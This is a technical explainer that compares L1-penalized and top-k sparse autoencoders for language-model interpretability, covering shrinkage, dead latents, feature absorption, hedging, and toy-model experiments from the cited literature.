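# Interpretability of latents in top-k and L1-penalized sparse autoencoders

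## How the two kinds of sparse autoencoder work and what is being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the language model produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. The SAE approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, each scaled by the activation of one SAE unit, called a latent. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept a person could name. There are two main ways to limit how many directions the SAE uses. An L1 SAE is trained with a penalty that grows with the total size of its latents' activations. A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The open question is whether this stricter rule produces latents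 that each represent a single concept or a combination of several.

### Why neurons are poor units, and what an SAE should recover

Researchers call a neuron, one entry of the activation vector, polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons make it hard to find meaning in a network by looking at one neuron at a time. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary by the AI company Anthropic of its early work on this problem, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a classic vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

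The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the studied network represents, such as the text being in Korean. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere, so when one is present, others appear slightly present too. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small false signals.

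In their simplest demonstration, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each neuron in that last network responds to several features, as polysemantic neurons do.

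Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. They also note that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so a successful SAE is not evidence for the theory of superposition that motivated the method.

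The theory explains why sparsity seemed like the right requirement. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition is useful only if features are rare, so each activation vector should be a sum of a few feature directions, and searching for directions that allow such short sums might recover the features. Each hidden unit of an SAE is called a latent. Its encoder direction determines what it detects in the activation vector, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Ideally, every latent is a single-feature latent, active when, and only when, one particular feature is present.

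Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so SAEs are trained on two proxies, accurate reconstruction and a small number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token would reveal no structure, even though it could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents.

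### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for the activation vector. All the SAEs compared here start by computing one number per latent, the pre-activations:

$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

They all use the same kind of linear decoder, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$, where $z$ holds the latents' final activations. Some versions treat the bias terms slightly differently. They differ mainly in how they compute $z$ from $u$ and in the loss.

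**L1 SAE.** The recipe that most later work took as its baseline comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(u), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Ideally, the training loss would penalize L0, the average number of latents active on a token. But a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it, and the loss penalizes the sum of activations instead. λ then controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers have to find its value by trial. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its output by halving all its activations and doubling the length of its decoder directions. The 2023 recipe prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

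**Top-k SAE.** Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, took up an older design in which a ranking replaces the penalty:

$$z = \text{TopK}(u), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

In a top-k SAE, k sets L0 directly. The two methods can also be combined. For example, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies sparsity regularizers to the activations before the top-k step in SAEs for an image model.

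**Batch top-k SAE.** A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or a dense technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by ranking activations across a whole batch. In a batch of B tokens, the SAE keeps the B × k largest activations, wherever they fall, so k becomes the average number of latents per token. One of the paper's SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's latents don't depend on the rest of the batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept.

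This example uses six latents, two tokens and k = 2 to show the difference. It assumes the same pre-activations in all three cases, although in practice each method would learn its own encoder.

| | Token A | Token B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −1.0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.5, −0.8 | |
| L1 SAE (ReLU) | 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 and 3 |
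| Top-k | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Batch top-k | 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |

The L1 penalty would add 4.0λ to the loss on token A and 1.4λ on token B. In the top-k row, the third latent does not fire on token A with a pre-activation of 0.4, but the second latent fires on token B with 0.3, because whether a latent fires in a top-k SAE depends on the other latents. In an L1 SAE, it depends only on the latent's own pre-activation. Latents in a batch top-k SAE compete during training, but once the fixed threshold is in place, whether each one fires also depends only on its own pre-activation.

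### Shrinkage, and the designs that avoid it

The L1 penalty lowers activations that ought to stay high. Take one latent with a decoder direction of length one, and suppose the activation vector contains an amount $a$ of that direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, its part of the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best permitted value is $f = 0$. The penalty therefore switches off weak activations, as intended, but it also has the unintended effect of reducing all the others by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 5 loses a tenth of its size and an activation of 1 loses half. Without the $\lambda$ term, as in a top-k SAE, the best value for an active latent is $f = a$.

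Gao and colleagues tested whether the L1 penalty shrinks activations in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the encoder's selection of active latents fixed, then searched for the non-negative activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU models the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In top-k models the adjustments were smaller and showed no upward bias. The new values improved reconstruction in both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them, so the rest of top-k's advantage must come from which latents fire or from the directions they have learned.

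A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into a gate that determines whether a latent is active and a magnitude path that determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. They then froze the directions of an ordinary L1 SAE for a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. They concluded that the Gated SAE had learned better directions. If so, the training rule affects what latents detect and write, as well as how strongly they activate.

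With the weight sharing its designers use, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with a cut-off above zero for each latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) builds in that cut-off directly. Its JumpReLU SAE leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training penalizes the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because a count has no useful gradient. The threshold helps when a latent's pre-activation is high if its feature is present and low, but sometimes positive, if it is absent. ReLU would keep those small positive values. A threshold can remove them without changing the activations when the feature is present, whereas lowering the bias enough to remove them would also reduce those activations by the same amount.

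Several comparisons use Gated or JumpReLU SAEs instead of a plain L1 SAE, so it helps to know what each shares with top-k SAEs.

| SAE | Sparsity penalty in training | A latent fires if |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of activations | its own pre-activation is above zero |
| Gated | L1, on the gate only | its own pre-activation is above a learned threshold |
| JumpReLU | Number of active latents | its own pre-activation is above a learned threshold |
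| Top-k | None | it ranks among the k largest on the token |
| Batch top-k | None | it ranks high enough in the batch (training) or passes a shared threshold (use) |

A Gated SAE is therefore an imperfect substitute for an L1 SAE, because it selects latents by a threshold even though its training includes an L1 penalty. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives both JumpReLU and top-k from a penalty on the number of active latents, and ReLU from a penalty on the sum of their activations. If JumpReLU and top-k SAEs share a fault that L1 SAEs lack, top-k's ranking of latents is probably not the cause, since JumpReLU does not rank them.

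### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own top-k runs up to 90% died when they took no precautions. Top-k selection makes the problem worse because a latent that drops out of the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the latent therefore stops receiving any gradient that could bring it back.

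*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes latents whose pre-activation is never positive from latents that are sometimes positive but never among the k largest. It analyzes an extreme case in which all activation vectors share one large constant offset. The offset then determines how the latents rank, so the same k latents are selected on every token. For randomly oriented latents, the dead share tends to 1 − k/n, where n is the number of latents, which is 99.2% for k = 64 and n = 8,192. Under ReLU, the same formula gives one half. Real SAEs should have a much smaller dead share than this limit, since the term $b_{\text{pre}}$ can subtract most of a shared offset.

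The standard remedy for dead latents in top-k SAEs is an auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. They use the highest-ranking dead latents (typically 512) to compute a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the SAE's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and add $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss with a weight of about 1/32. Together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this left 7% of latents dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. Batch top-k SAEs use the same loss. Early L1 SAEs instead relied on resampling, the periodic re-initialization of dead latents. In practice, then, top-k SAEs combine a ranking with an extra loss that trains some latents to reconstruct the remaining error, and a difference from L1 SAEs could come from either.

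### Three ways to miss a single feature

A latent can fall short of the ideal in more than one way, and the word "polysemantic" tends to blur them.

A *mixed latent* fires when any of several unrelated features is present, like a logical "or". An SAE latent that fired on either Korean text or HTTP requests would have the same problem as a neuron that responds to unrelated features.

A *composed latent* fires only on a particular combination of features that also occur separately. For example, a latent might fire on hostile reviews of books but not on friendly reviews of books or hostile reviews of toasters. This latent has a clear description, and a reader who saw its examples would call it interpretable, but it fails to detect either hostility or book reviews in general.

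The remaining problem is a *distributed feature*, one that several latents carry jointly, with none sufficient alone. Suppose the network represents sentiment along a direction pointing north-east, and the SAE has one latent pointing north and another pointing east. Their sum is right whenever both fire, so the reconstruction error doesn't show the problem, but each latent is 45 degrees off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, that changing a few important latents can be enough to alter a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, since the concept disappears only once every latent carrying it is zeroed.

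The second category is hard to define because whether a latent counts as composed depends on which features one takes as basic. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features and "cat + car" as a mixture, which seems right. But their preferred working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Such a network might well devote a neuron to hostile book reviews, which would then count as a basic feature rather than a composed one.

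### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The most important variable is sparsity. Only top-k SAEs hit a target L0 exactly, so researchers comparing them with L1 SAEs must interpolate or pick the nearest match. Bussmann and colleagues complain that picking the nearest match has led to direct comparisons between SAEs of significantly different sparsity, as in the JumpReLU study. L0 is also an unreliable measure for L1 SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mentions cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

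The two kinds of SAE can instead be matched on reconstruction error, and the choice can affect the result of the comparison. Top-k SAEs generally reconstruct better at a given L0, so they need fewer active latents to reach the same error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the Gated study, acknowledge that L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 and contribute little, and that pruning them might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU model with a low L1 penalty and imposing top-k or a threshold afterwards sometimes works better than training with a higher penalty.

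Width, the number of latents, matters because a wider SAE reconstructs more easily whatever its latents mean. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason. Dead latents complicate it, since an SAE with half its latents dead is in effect half as wide. Training length varies enormously between studies: Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion tokens, while the JumpReLU study of Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 8 billion. (Neither included a plain L1 SAE.)

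The comparison also depends on which L1 recipe is used. In April 2024 the same *Circuits Updates* published a revised one. Instead of fixing the length of the decoder directions, it multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which also stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions. It raises λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. Fewer than 1% of latents end up dead, even without resampling. Shrinkage remains, and Anthropic lists it among the things still to improve. If a top-k SAE outperforms one trained with the 2023 recipe, the cause may be that recipe's dead latents or optimizer settings rather than the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues used the older set-up with resampling for their GPT-2 baselines and adopted the main 2024 changes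 for GPT-4. Their baselines generally had few dead latents, which removes that concern but not the one about optimizer settings.

### The shared testbed

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for SAEBench, and this suite is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It covers seven architectures: ReLU with an L1 penalty (for which they cite the April 2024 recipe), top-k, batch top-k, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing (a variant of the penalty) and Matryoshka batch top-k, a nested design that learns coarse and fine latents together. Each architecture comes in widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The activations come from a middle layer of each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

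This design controls for width, data and training length, and the wide sweep of L0 lets a reader compare whole curves instead of single points. However, SAEs whose sparsity depends on a penalty could still miss their sparsity targets, and the results run up to an L0 of about 1,000. The token budget is a sixteenth of that in the JumpReLU study and is the same at every width, so a latent in a wide SAE gets less training than one in a narrow SAE. For top-k and ReLU SAEs of the middle width, Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement on many metrics came within the first 50 million tokens. They caution that larger budgets may still be worthwhile, especially for wider SAEs, and they see the clearest differences between architectures in the widest ones.

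## What the two training rules reward in theory

We can partly predict from the two loss functions which latents each kind of SAE should learn. The easiest way is to invent data with known features, write down two sets of latents that both reconstruct the data perfectly, and compare their losses. In the examples below, every feature is a direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and a feature that is present contributes exactly one unit of its direction. Decoder directions also have length one, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero.

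### Colour and shape: features that vary independently

Suppose each input is a coloured shape, so that $x = c_i + s_j$ for some colour $i$ and shape $j$, and every colour occurs with every shape. One SAE has a latent for each colour and a latent for each shape. On a red square, the red latent and the square latent both fire at 1. Another SAE has a composed latent for each colour-shape pair, with decoder direction $(c_i + s_j)/\sqrt{2}$. On a red square, only the red-square latent fires, at $\sqrt{2}$, the length of $x$.

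| | Latents needed for m colours and n shapes | L0 | Sum of activations | Error if k = 2 | Error if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | m + n | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Composed latents | m × n | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU encoder can implement the composed version. If the red-square latent has the encoder direction $\sqrt{2}(c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}})$ and a bias of −√2, its pre-activation is √2 on a red square and 0 on a red circle or a blue square.

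The L1 penalty therefore favours composed latents, by (2 − √2)λ ≈ 0.59λ per input. Composed latents still have the lower loss when shrinkage is included. If each activation settles at its best value, λ/2 below the full amount, the losses are 2λ − λ²/2 for separate latents and √2λ − λ²/4 for composed ones. The loss for composed latents is smaller for every λ below 2. At λ = 2, the separate latents stop firing. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examined this concern about the L1 penalty in simulation.

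Width limits composition, because ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 separate latents but 100 composed ones. Two colours and two shapes need four latents either way, so very small examples exaggerate the problem of composition. An L1 SAE with a few spare latents could still add a single red-square latent to the separate set. To lower its L1 penalty, it would also have to stop the red and square latents from firing on red squares, for instance by changing the red latent's encoder direction to $c_{\text{red}} - s_{\text{square}}$. The red latent would then fire on everything red except squares.

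The red-square latent is worth having only if using that latent for something else wouldn't lower the loss more. With λ = 0.1, a latent for a feature the SAE doesn't yet represent lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs, while the red-square latent lowers it by about 0.056 per red square. Red squares would have to be about 16 times as common as the missing feature for the red-square latent to lower the loss more overall, so at realistic widths the L1 penalty should produce composed latents mainly for very common combinations.

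Top-k does not penalize activation size. With k = 2, separate and composed latents both reach zero loss, so the outcome depends on initialization and the optimizer. With k = 1, separate latents can reconstruct only the colour or the shape, which leaves an error of 1 on every input. The autoencoder must then learn composed latents to reach zero loss, provided its dictionary is large enough to hold them.

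### A specific feature that always brings a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the example of the word "short", which always starts with S. Write $g$ for the general feature "starts with S" and $s$ for the specific feature "is the word short". An input contains either $g$ alone or $g + s$, never $s$ alone. With separate latents, the word "short" costs two active latents and a sum of activations of 2. Now consider these weights, with no biases:

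| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on $g$ | Activation on $g + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | $g - s$ | $g$ | 1 | 0 |
| Specific latent | $\sqrt{2}\,s$ | $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | √2 |

Reconstruction is still perfect. On "short", L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of activations falls from 2 to √2. This is called feature absorption. The general latent looks like a detector of words starting with S but does not activate on "short", because the specific latent now reconstructs both features. Unlike the red-square latent, absorption adds no latents, so it does not require a large dictionary.

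An L1 SAE can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent's encoder direction is $g - \delta s$ and the specific latent's decoder direction is $s + \delta g$. Reconstruction is exact at every δ, and on "short" the sum of activations is 2 − δ. It ends at 1 instead of √2 only because their decoder direction grows longer as δ rises. Multiplying each activation by its decoder length, as Anthropic's 2024 recipe does, gives

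$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to √2. Gradient descent therefore meets a downhill slope from the start.

In a top-k SAE, absorption frees one of the k slots on the word "short". The ranking can also turn off the general latent without the negative encoder weight. Suppose each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, which is $g$ for the general latent and $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ for the absorbing latent. On $g$ alone, their pre-activations are 1 and 0.71, so with k = 1 only the general latent fires. On $g + s$, they are 1 and 1.41, so only the absorbing latent fires. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption from simulated L1 SAEs, but tying should not help in a top-k SAE with k = 1, because the ranking can still turn off the general latent.

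When features vary in strength, as real ones do, only the L1 penalty rewards partial absorption. The absorbing latent has one decoder direction, so it writes $g$ and $s$ in a fixed ratio. If $s$ always has strength 1 and $g$ varies but never falls below 0.8, the absorbing latent in an L1 SAE can write 0.8 of $g$ and the general latent can write the rest. When $g$ has strength 1, the activations add up to 0.2 + 1.28 = 1.48, compared with 2 without absorption. But both latents still fire, so L0 stays at 2 and partial absorption doesn't free a slot in a top-k SAE. Absorption frees a slot only if the general latent stays off, which introduces error. If $g$ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01.

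### Scarce and surplus k

Whether the freed slot makes up for the added error of 0.01 depends on what else it can reconstruct. When features are perpendicular, leaving out one of strength m adds m² to the error. A free slot can therefore reduce the error by the square of the strongest feature still left out on that token, or by nothing if none is left out. In this example, absorption lowers the total error if the token has an unrepresented feature stronger than 0.1. The L1 penalty, by contrast, falls by the same 0.59λ on every token where the two features occur together at full strength, whatever else the token contains.

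Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that giving each feature its own latent is not a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs have more than k active features. On a token where latent i fires and feature j is present but its latent has missed the top k, rotating latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j lowers the error by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On other tokens the rotation can raise the error, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough rotation always lowers the total error. Training therefore moves away from separate latents even if it starts with them.

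The proof assumes perpendicular features, tied encoder and decoder directions, and no biases. It implies that latent i will always pick up a positive trace of feature j, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report negative traces in simulations when two features tend not to occur together. The missing biases probably explain the difference. A decoder bias can add the average amount of a neglected feature to every token's reconstruction, and latent i then has to correct that amount upwards or downwards.

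Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate the distortion with two features and k = 1. One feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and the second never occurs alone. Separate latents leave an average error of 0.4, and tilting the first latent partway towards the second feature reduces it to about 0.15. But this is an instance of the general-and-specific case, and the optimum is full absorption: the two tied latents described above, $g$ and $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, reduce the error to zero. Their calculation does not reach this solution because it keeps the second latent fixed.

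A different problem arises when k exceeds the number of features present. Two latents with decoder directions $(c_{\text{red}} + v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c_{\text{red}} - v)/\sqrt{2}$, where $v$ is any perpendicular direction of length one, can each fire at 1/√2 and together reconstruct red exactly, which makes red a distributed feature. L1 discourages this because the pair incurs a penalty of √2, while a single red latent would incur a penalty of 1. Top-k does not penalize the pair as long as there are spare slots. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions of the activation vector. The reconstruction error then provides very little information about which directions the latents should have.

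Too small a k pushes latents away from representing single features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that too large a k creates no equivalent pressure towards wrong latents. It only removes the pressure that keeps each latent to a single feature.

In the same SAE, a fixed k can be too small for some tokens and too large for others. With k = 3, a full stop with one feature has two slots to spare, while a technical term with five features is two short. The same latents have to serve both tokens. Batch top-k can give the full stop one slot and the technical term five, but it allocates slots by activation size, not by number of features. If a batch contains one token with two features of strength 0.5 and another with four of strength 1, batch top-k with k = 2 gives all four slots to the second token. The total squared error is 0.5, compared with 2 for ordinary top-k, but the first token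 gets no latents.

Batch top-k also rewards absorption on easy tokens, because a harder token in the same batch can use the freed slot. In an ordinary top-k SAE, that slot would have no use. Batch top-k should therefore reduce the damage from surplus slots, but it still rewards absorption on every token as long as slots are scarce somewhere in the batch. After training, a batch top-k SAE applies one threshold to all latents, which may be too high for some and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this happens at large k.

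It is uncertain how scarce k is in practice. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so an extra slot always helps reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is roughly 200 to 250, and they found that most public SAEs with a listed L0 are below 100. Their estimate relies on tests on labelled concepts and on an indirect sign, how similar the decoder directions are to one another. If the estimate is about right, the SAEBench targets of 20 to 160 are scarce for that model and those of 320 and 640 are surplus.

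### Too wide and too narrow

Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE that reconstructs perfectly with k = 1. It extends the coloured-shape example to every combination of features at every relative strength, each with its own latent. The active latent doesn't show that a red square and a red circle have anything in common. Gao and colleagues add that, with their initialization, such an SAE would be optimal before any training, because random directions would already cover the whole space.

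The L1 penalty has the same limit. By the triangle inequality, activations on decoder directions of length one can never add up to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct:

$$\sum_i z_i \;\ge\; \Big\| \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\| = \|x\|$$

A single latent pointing along $x$ reaches this minimum, which is why √2 was the lowest L1 penalty in both examples. With unlimited width, the L1 penalty therefore also favors one latent per direction, whereas top-k training with a large k does not particularly favor this solution. Neither limit is close in practice, since 100 features occurring ten at a time can form about 17 trillion combinations.

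When a sparse autoencoder has too few latents, minimizing reconstruction error favors mixing features in one latent, whatever the sparsity rule. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In one of their examples, a single latent must represent a general feature that occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature on 10%. The error is lowest when the latent points about 17 degrees away from the general feature, towards the specific one. Adding latents reduces hedging but allows more absorption.

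An L1 penalty can prevent some hedging. If two features are positively correlated but also occur apart, a latent for the first that is tilted towards the second fires on more inputs, and each firing adds to the loss. The penalty doesn't help when the second feature never occurs without the first, or when the two are negatively correlated. Top-k training has no such penalty.

Too little width is also the only reason in these examples to learn a mixed latent. A latent that fires on either Korean text or HTTP requests has only one decoder direction, which cannot fit both, so it adds error without making the code any sparser than two separate latents would. The theory mostly predicts "and" latents, and predicts "or" latents only where the autoencoder has too few latents to learn separate ones.

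### A lemma that covers both rules

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) motivate a new training method with a lemma that L1 and top-k both strictly favour splitting and absorption over separate latents when reconstruction is equal.

In their set-up, every input contains an amount $z_1$ of some feature, and some inputs also contain an amount $z_2$ of a perpendicular component. On those inputs, a share α of the feature moves from the first latent to the second. The activations become

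$$(1 - \alpha)\,z_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}.$$

At α = 0 the two latents are separate, and at α = 1 the second has completely taken over the first's role. Any α above zero lowers the sum of the two activations, which proves the claim for the L1 penalty. For top-k, the proof relies on L0 dropping from 2 to 1 at α = 1. In the "short" example, $z_1 = z_2 = 1$.

The lemma's claim about top-k SAEs assumes, without saying so, that k is too small to represent all the features at once. A top-k SAE's main loss is its reconstruction error, so two sets of latents that reconstruct equally well have the same main loss. Jin and colleagues argue that the SAE can use the saved slot for other features. That requires features the SAE is not already reconstructing, and once it reconstructs them, the two reconstructions are no longer equal. With two features and k = 2, there are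 no other features to add, so the claim is false.

Unless slots are scarce, the top-k rule also gives training no gradual path to absorption. At α = 0.5 both latents still fire, so no slot is free, whereas the L1 cost has been falling since α = 0. When slots are scarce, "starts with S" may miss the top k on the word "short" while the specific latent fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument then applies, and rotating the specific latent towards "starts with S" lowers the error immediately.

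The lemma also assumes that $z_1$ and $z_2$ keep the same ratio on every input, since one decoder direction can only write them in one ratio. (Jin and colleagues' formula for this direction omits the two amounts and makes α = 0 the fully shared case, contrary to their text.) When the ratio varies, the L1 part of the lemma still holds in the form of partial absorption, but top-k can free the slot only with some error.

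Finally, the lemma covers only cases where the second component never occurs without the first. This holds for "short" and "starts with S", but not for squares and red things. If some squares are blue, a latent that writes both square and red wrongly adds red to them, and the SAE needs another latent for blue squares. The lemma therefore applies to absorption, and does not show that either rule favours composed latents for independent features at a fixed width.

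## Experiments on data whose true features are known

The theory so far assumes perpendicular features and a handful of latents. Simulations can test it where these assumptions don't hold. Researchers choose feature directions, decide how often each feature occurs and with which others, and add up the features present on each input to make an artificial activation vector. They then train an SAE on these vectors and compare its latents with the directions they chose.

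### Setting L0 below or above the true value

*Sparse but Wrong* tests the effects of setting k too low and too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each occurred on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Four of the features were uncorrelated with one another, but each had a correlation of 0.4 with the fifth. A batch top-k SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which batch top-k allows because k is an average. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the first four features each gained a positive component of the fifth feature, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, this component was negative, and when the correlation was zero, the latents did not mix features.

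Their proof predicts the drift away from a correct start, but not the lack of mixing at zero correlation. The biases that the proof leaves out probably explain this too. If the neglected feature is independent of the others, a decoder bias can supply its average amount, so the other latents have nothing to correct. Correlation is therefore probably the trigger for mixing in a trained SAE. Most features in language models are likely to be correlated with some others, so mixing remains a concern there.

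The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. A larger simulation had 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature occurred on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 was 11.

| L0 of the SAE | Decoder directions compared with the true features |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, and latents for frequent features are the worst |
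| 11 | All correct |
| 18 | Many correct, others mix features |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE reconstructed the data better even though its latents were wrong, so top-k's better reconstruction at a given L0 is weak evidence that its latents are better, at least when L0 is low.

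Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and it ended with the correct features. They trained another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11, and it still had many wrong latents at the end of training. This fits their claim that latents are pushed towards mixtures of features only when k is too small. However, the second SAE had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so it might have recovered further with more training.

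They repeated part of this with JumpReLU SAEs. Their decoder directions also became more alike as L0 moved away from 11, so ranking probably doesn't cause the mixing. JumpReLU had the advantage that its L0 stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths, whereas a batch top-k SAE has whatever L0 the researcher picks.

Neither simulation included an L1 SAE. Based on the shrinkage formula, its L0 might also settle near the true value, because a moderate penalty would shrink activations without reducing any to zero. This reasoning doesn't account for composed latents and absorption, both of which lower L0.

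### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with one latent on data with two perpendicular features of strength one. The first feature occurred on a quarter of inputs. They varied how often the second occurred when the first was present and when it was absent.

| Relation between the features | Second feature when first is present / absent | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
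|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | The first feature only | None needed |
| Second requires the first | 20% / 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second | No help |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | The first, plus some of the second | Removes the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | The first, minus some of the second | No help |

The results match the theory in every row. When the features were positively correlated, mixing occurred at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. When they were independent, the decoder bias learned the second feature with a magnitude of 0.2, exactly its frequency, which supports the explanation above for why mixing doesn't occur at zero correlation. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both features correctly despite a positive or negative correlation, but in the hierarchical case a second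 latent leads to absorption.

The best k also depends on the SAE's width, and a k that suits a wide SAE can be too large for a narrow one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present in each input, although they still contained traces of rarer features.

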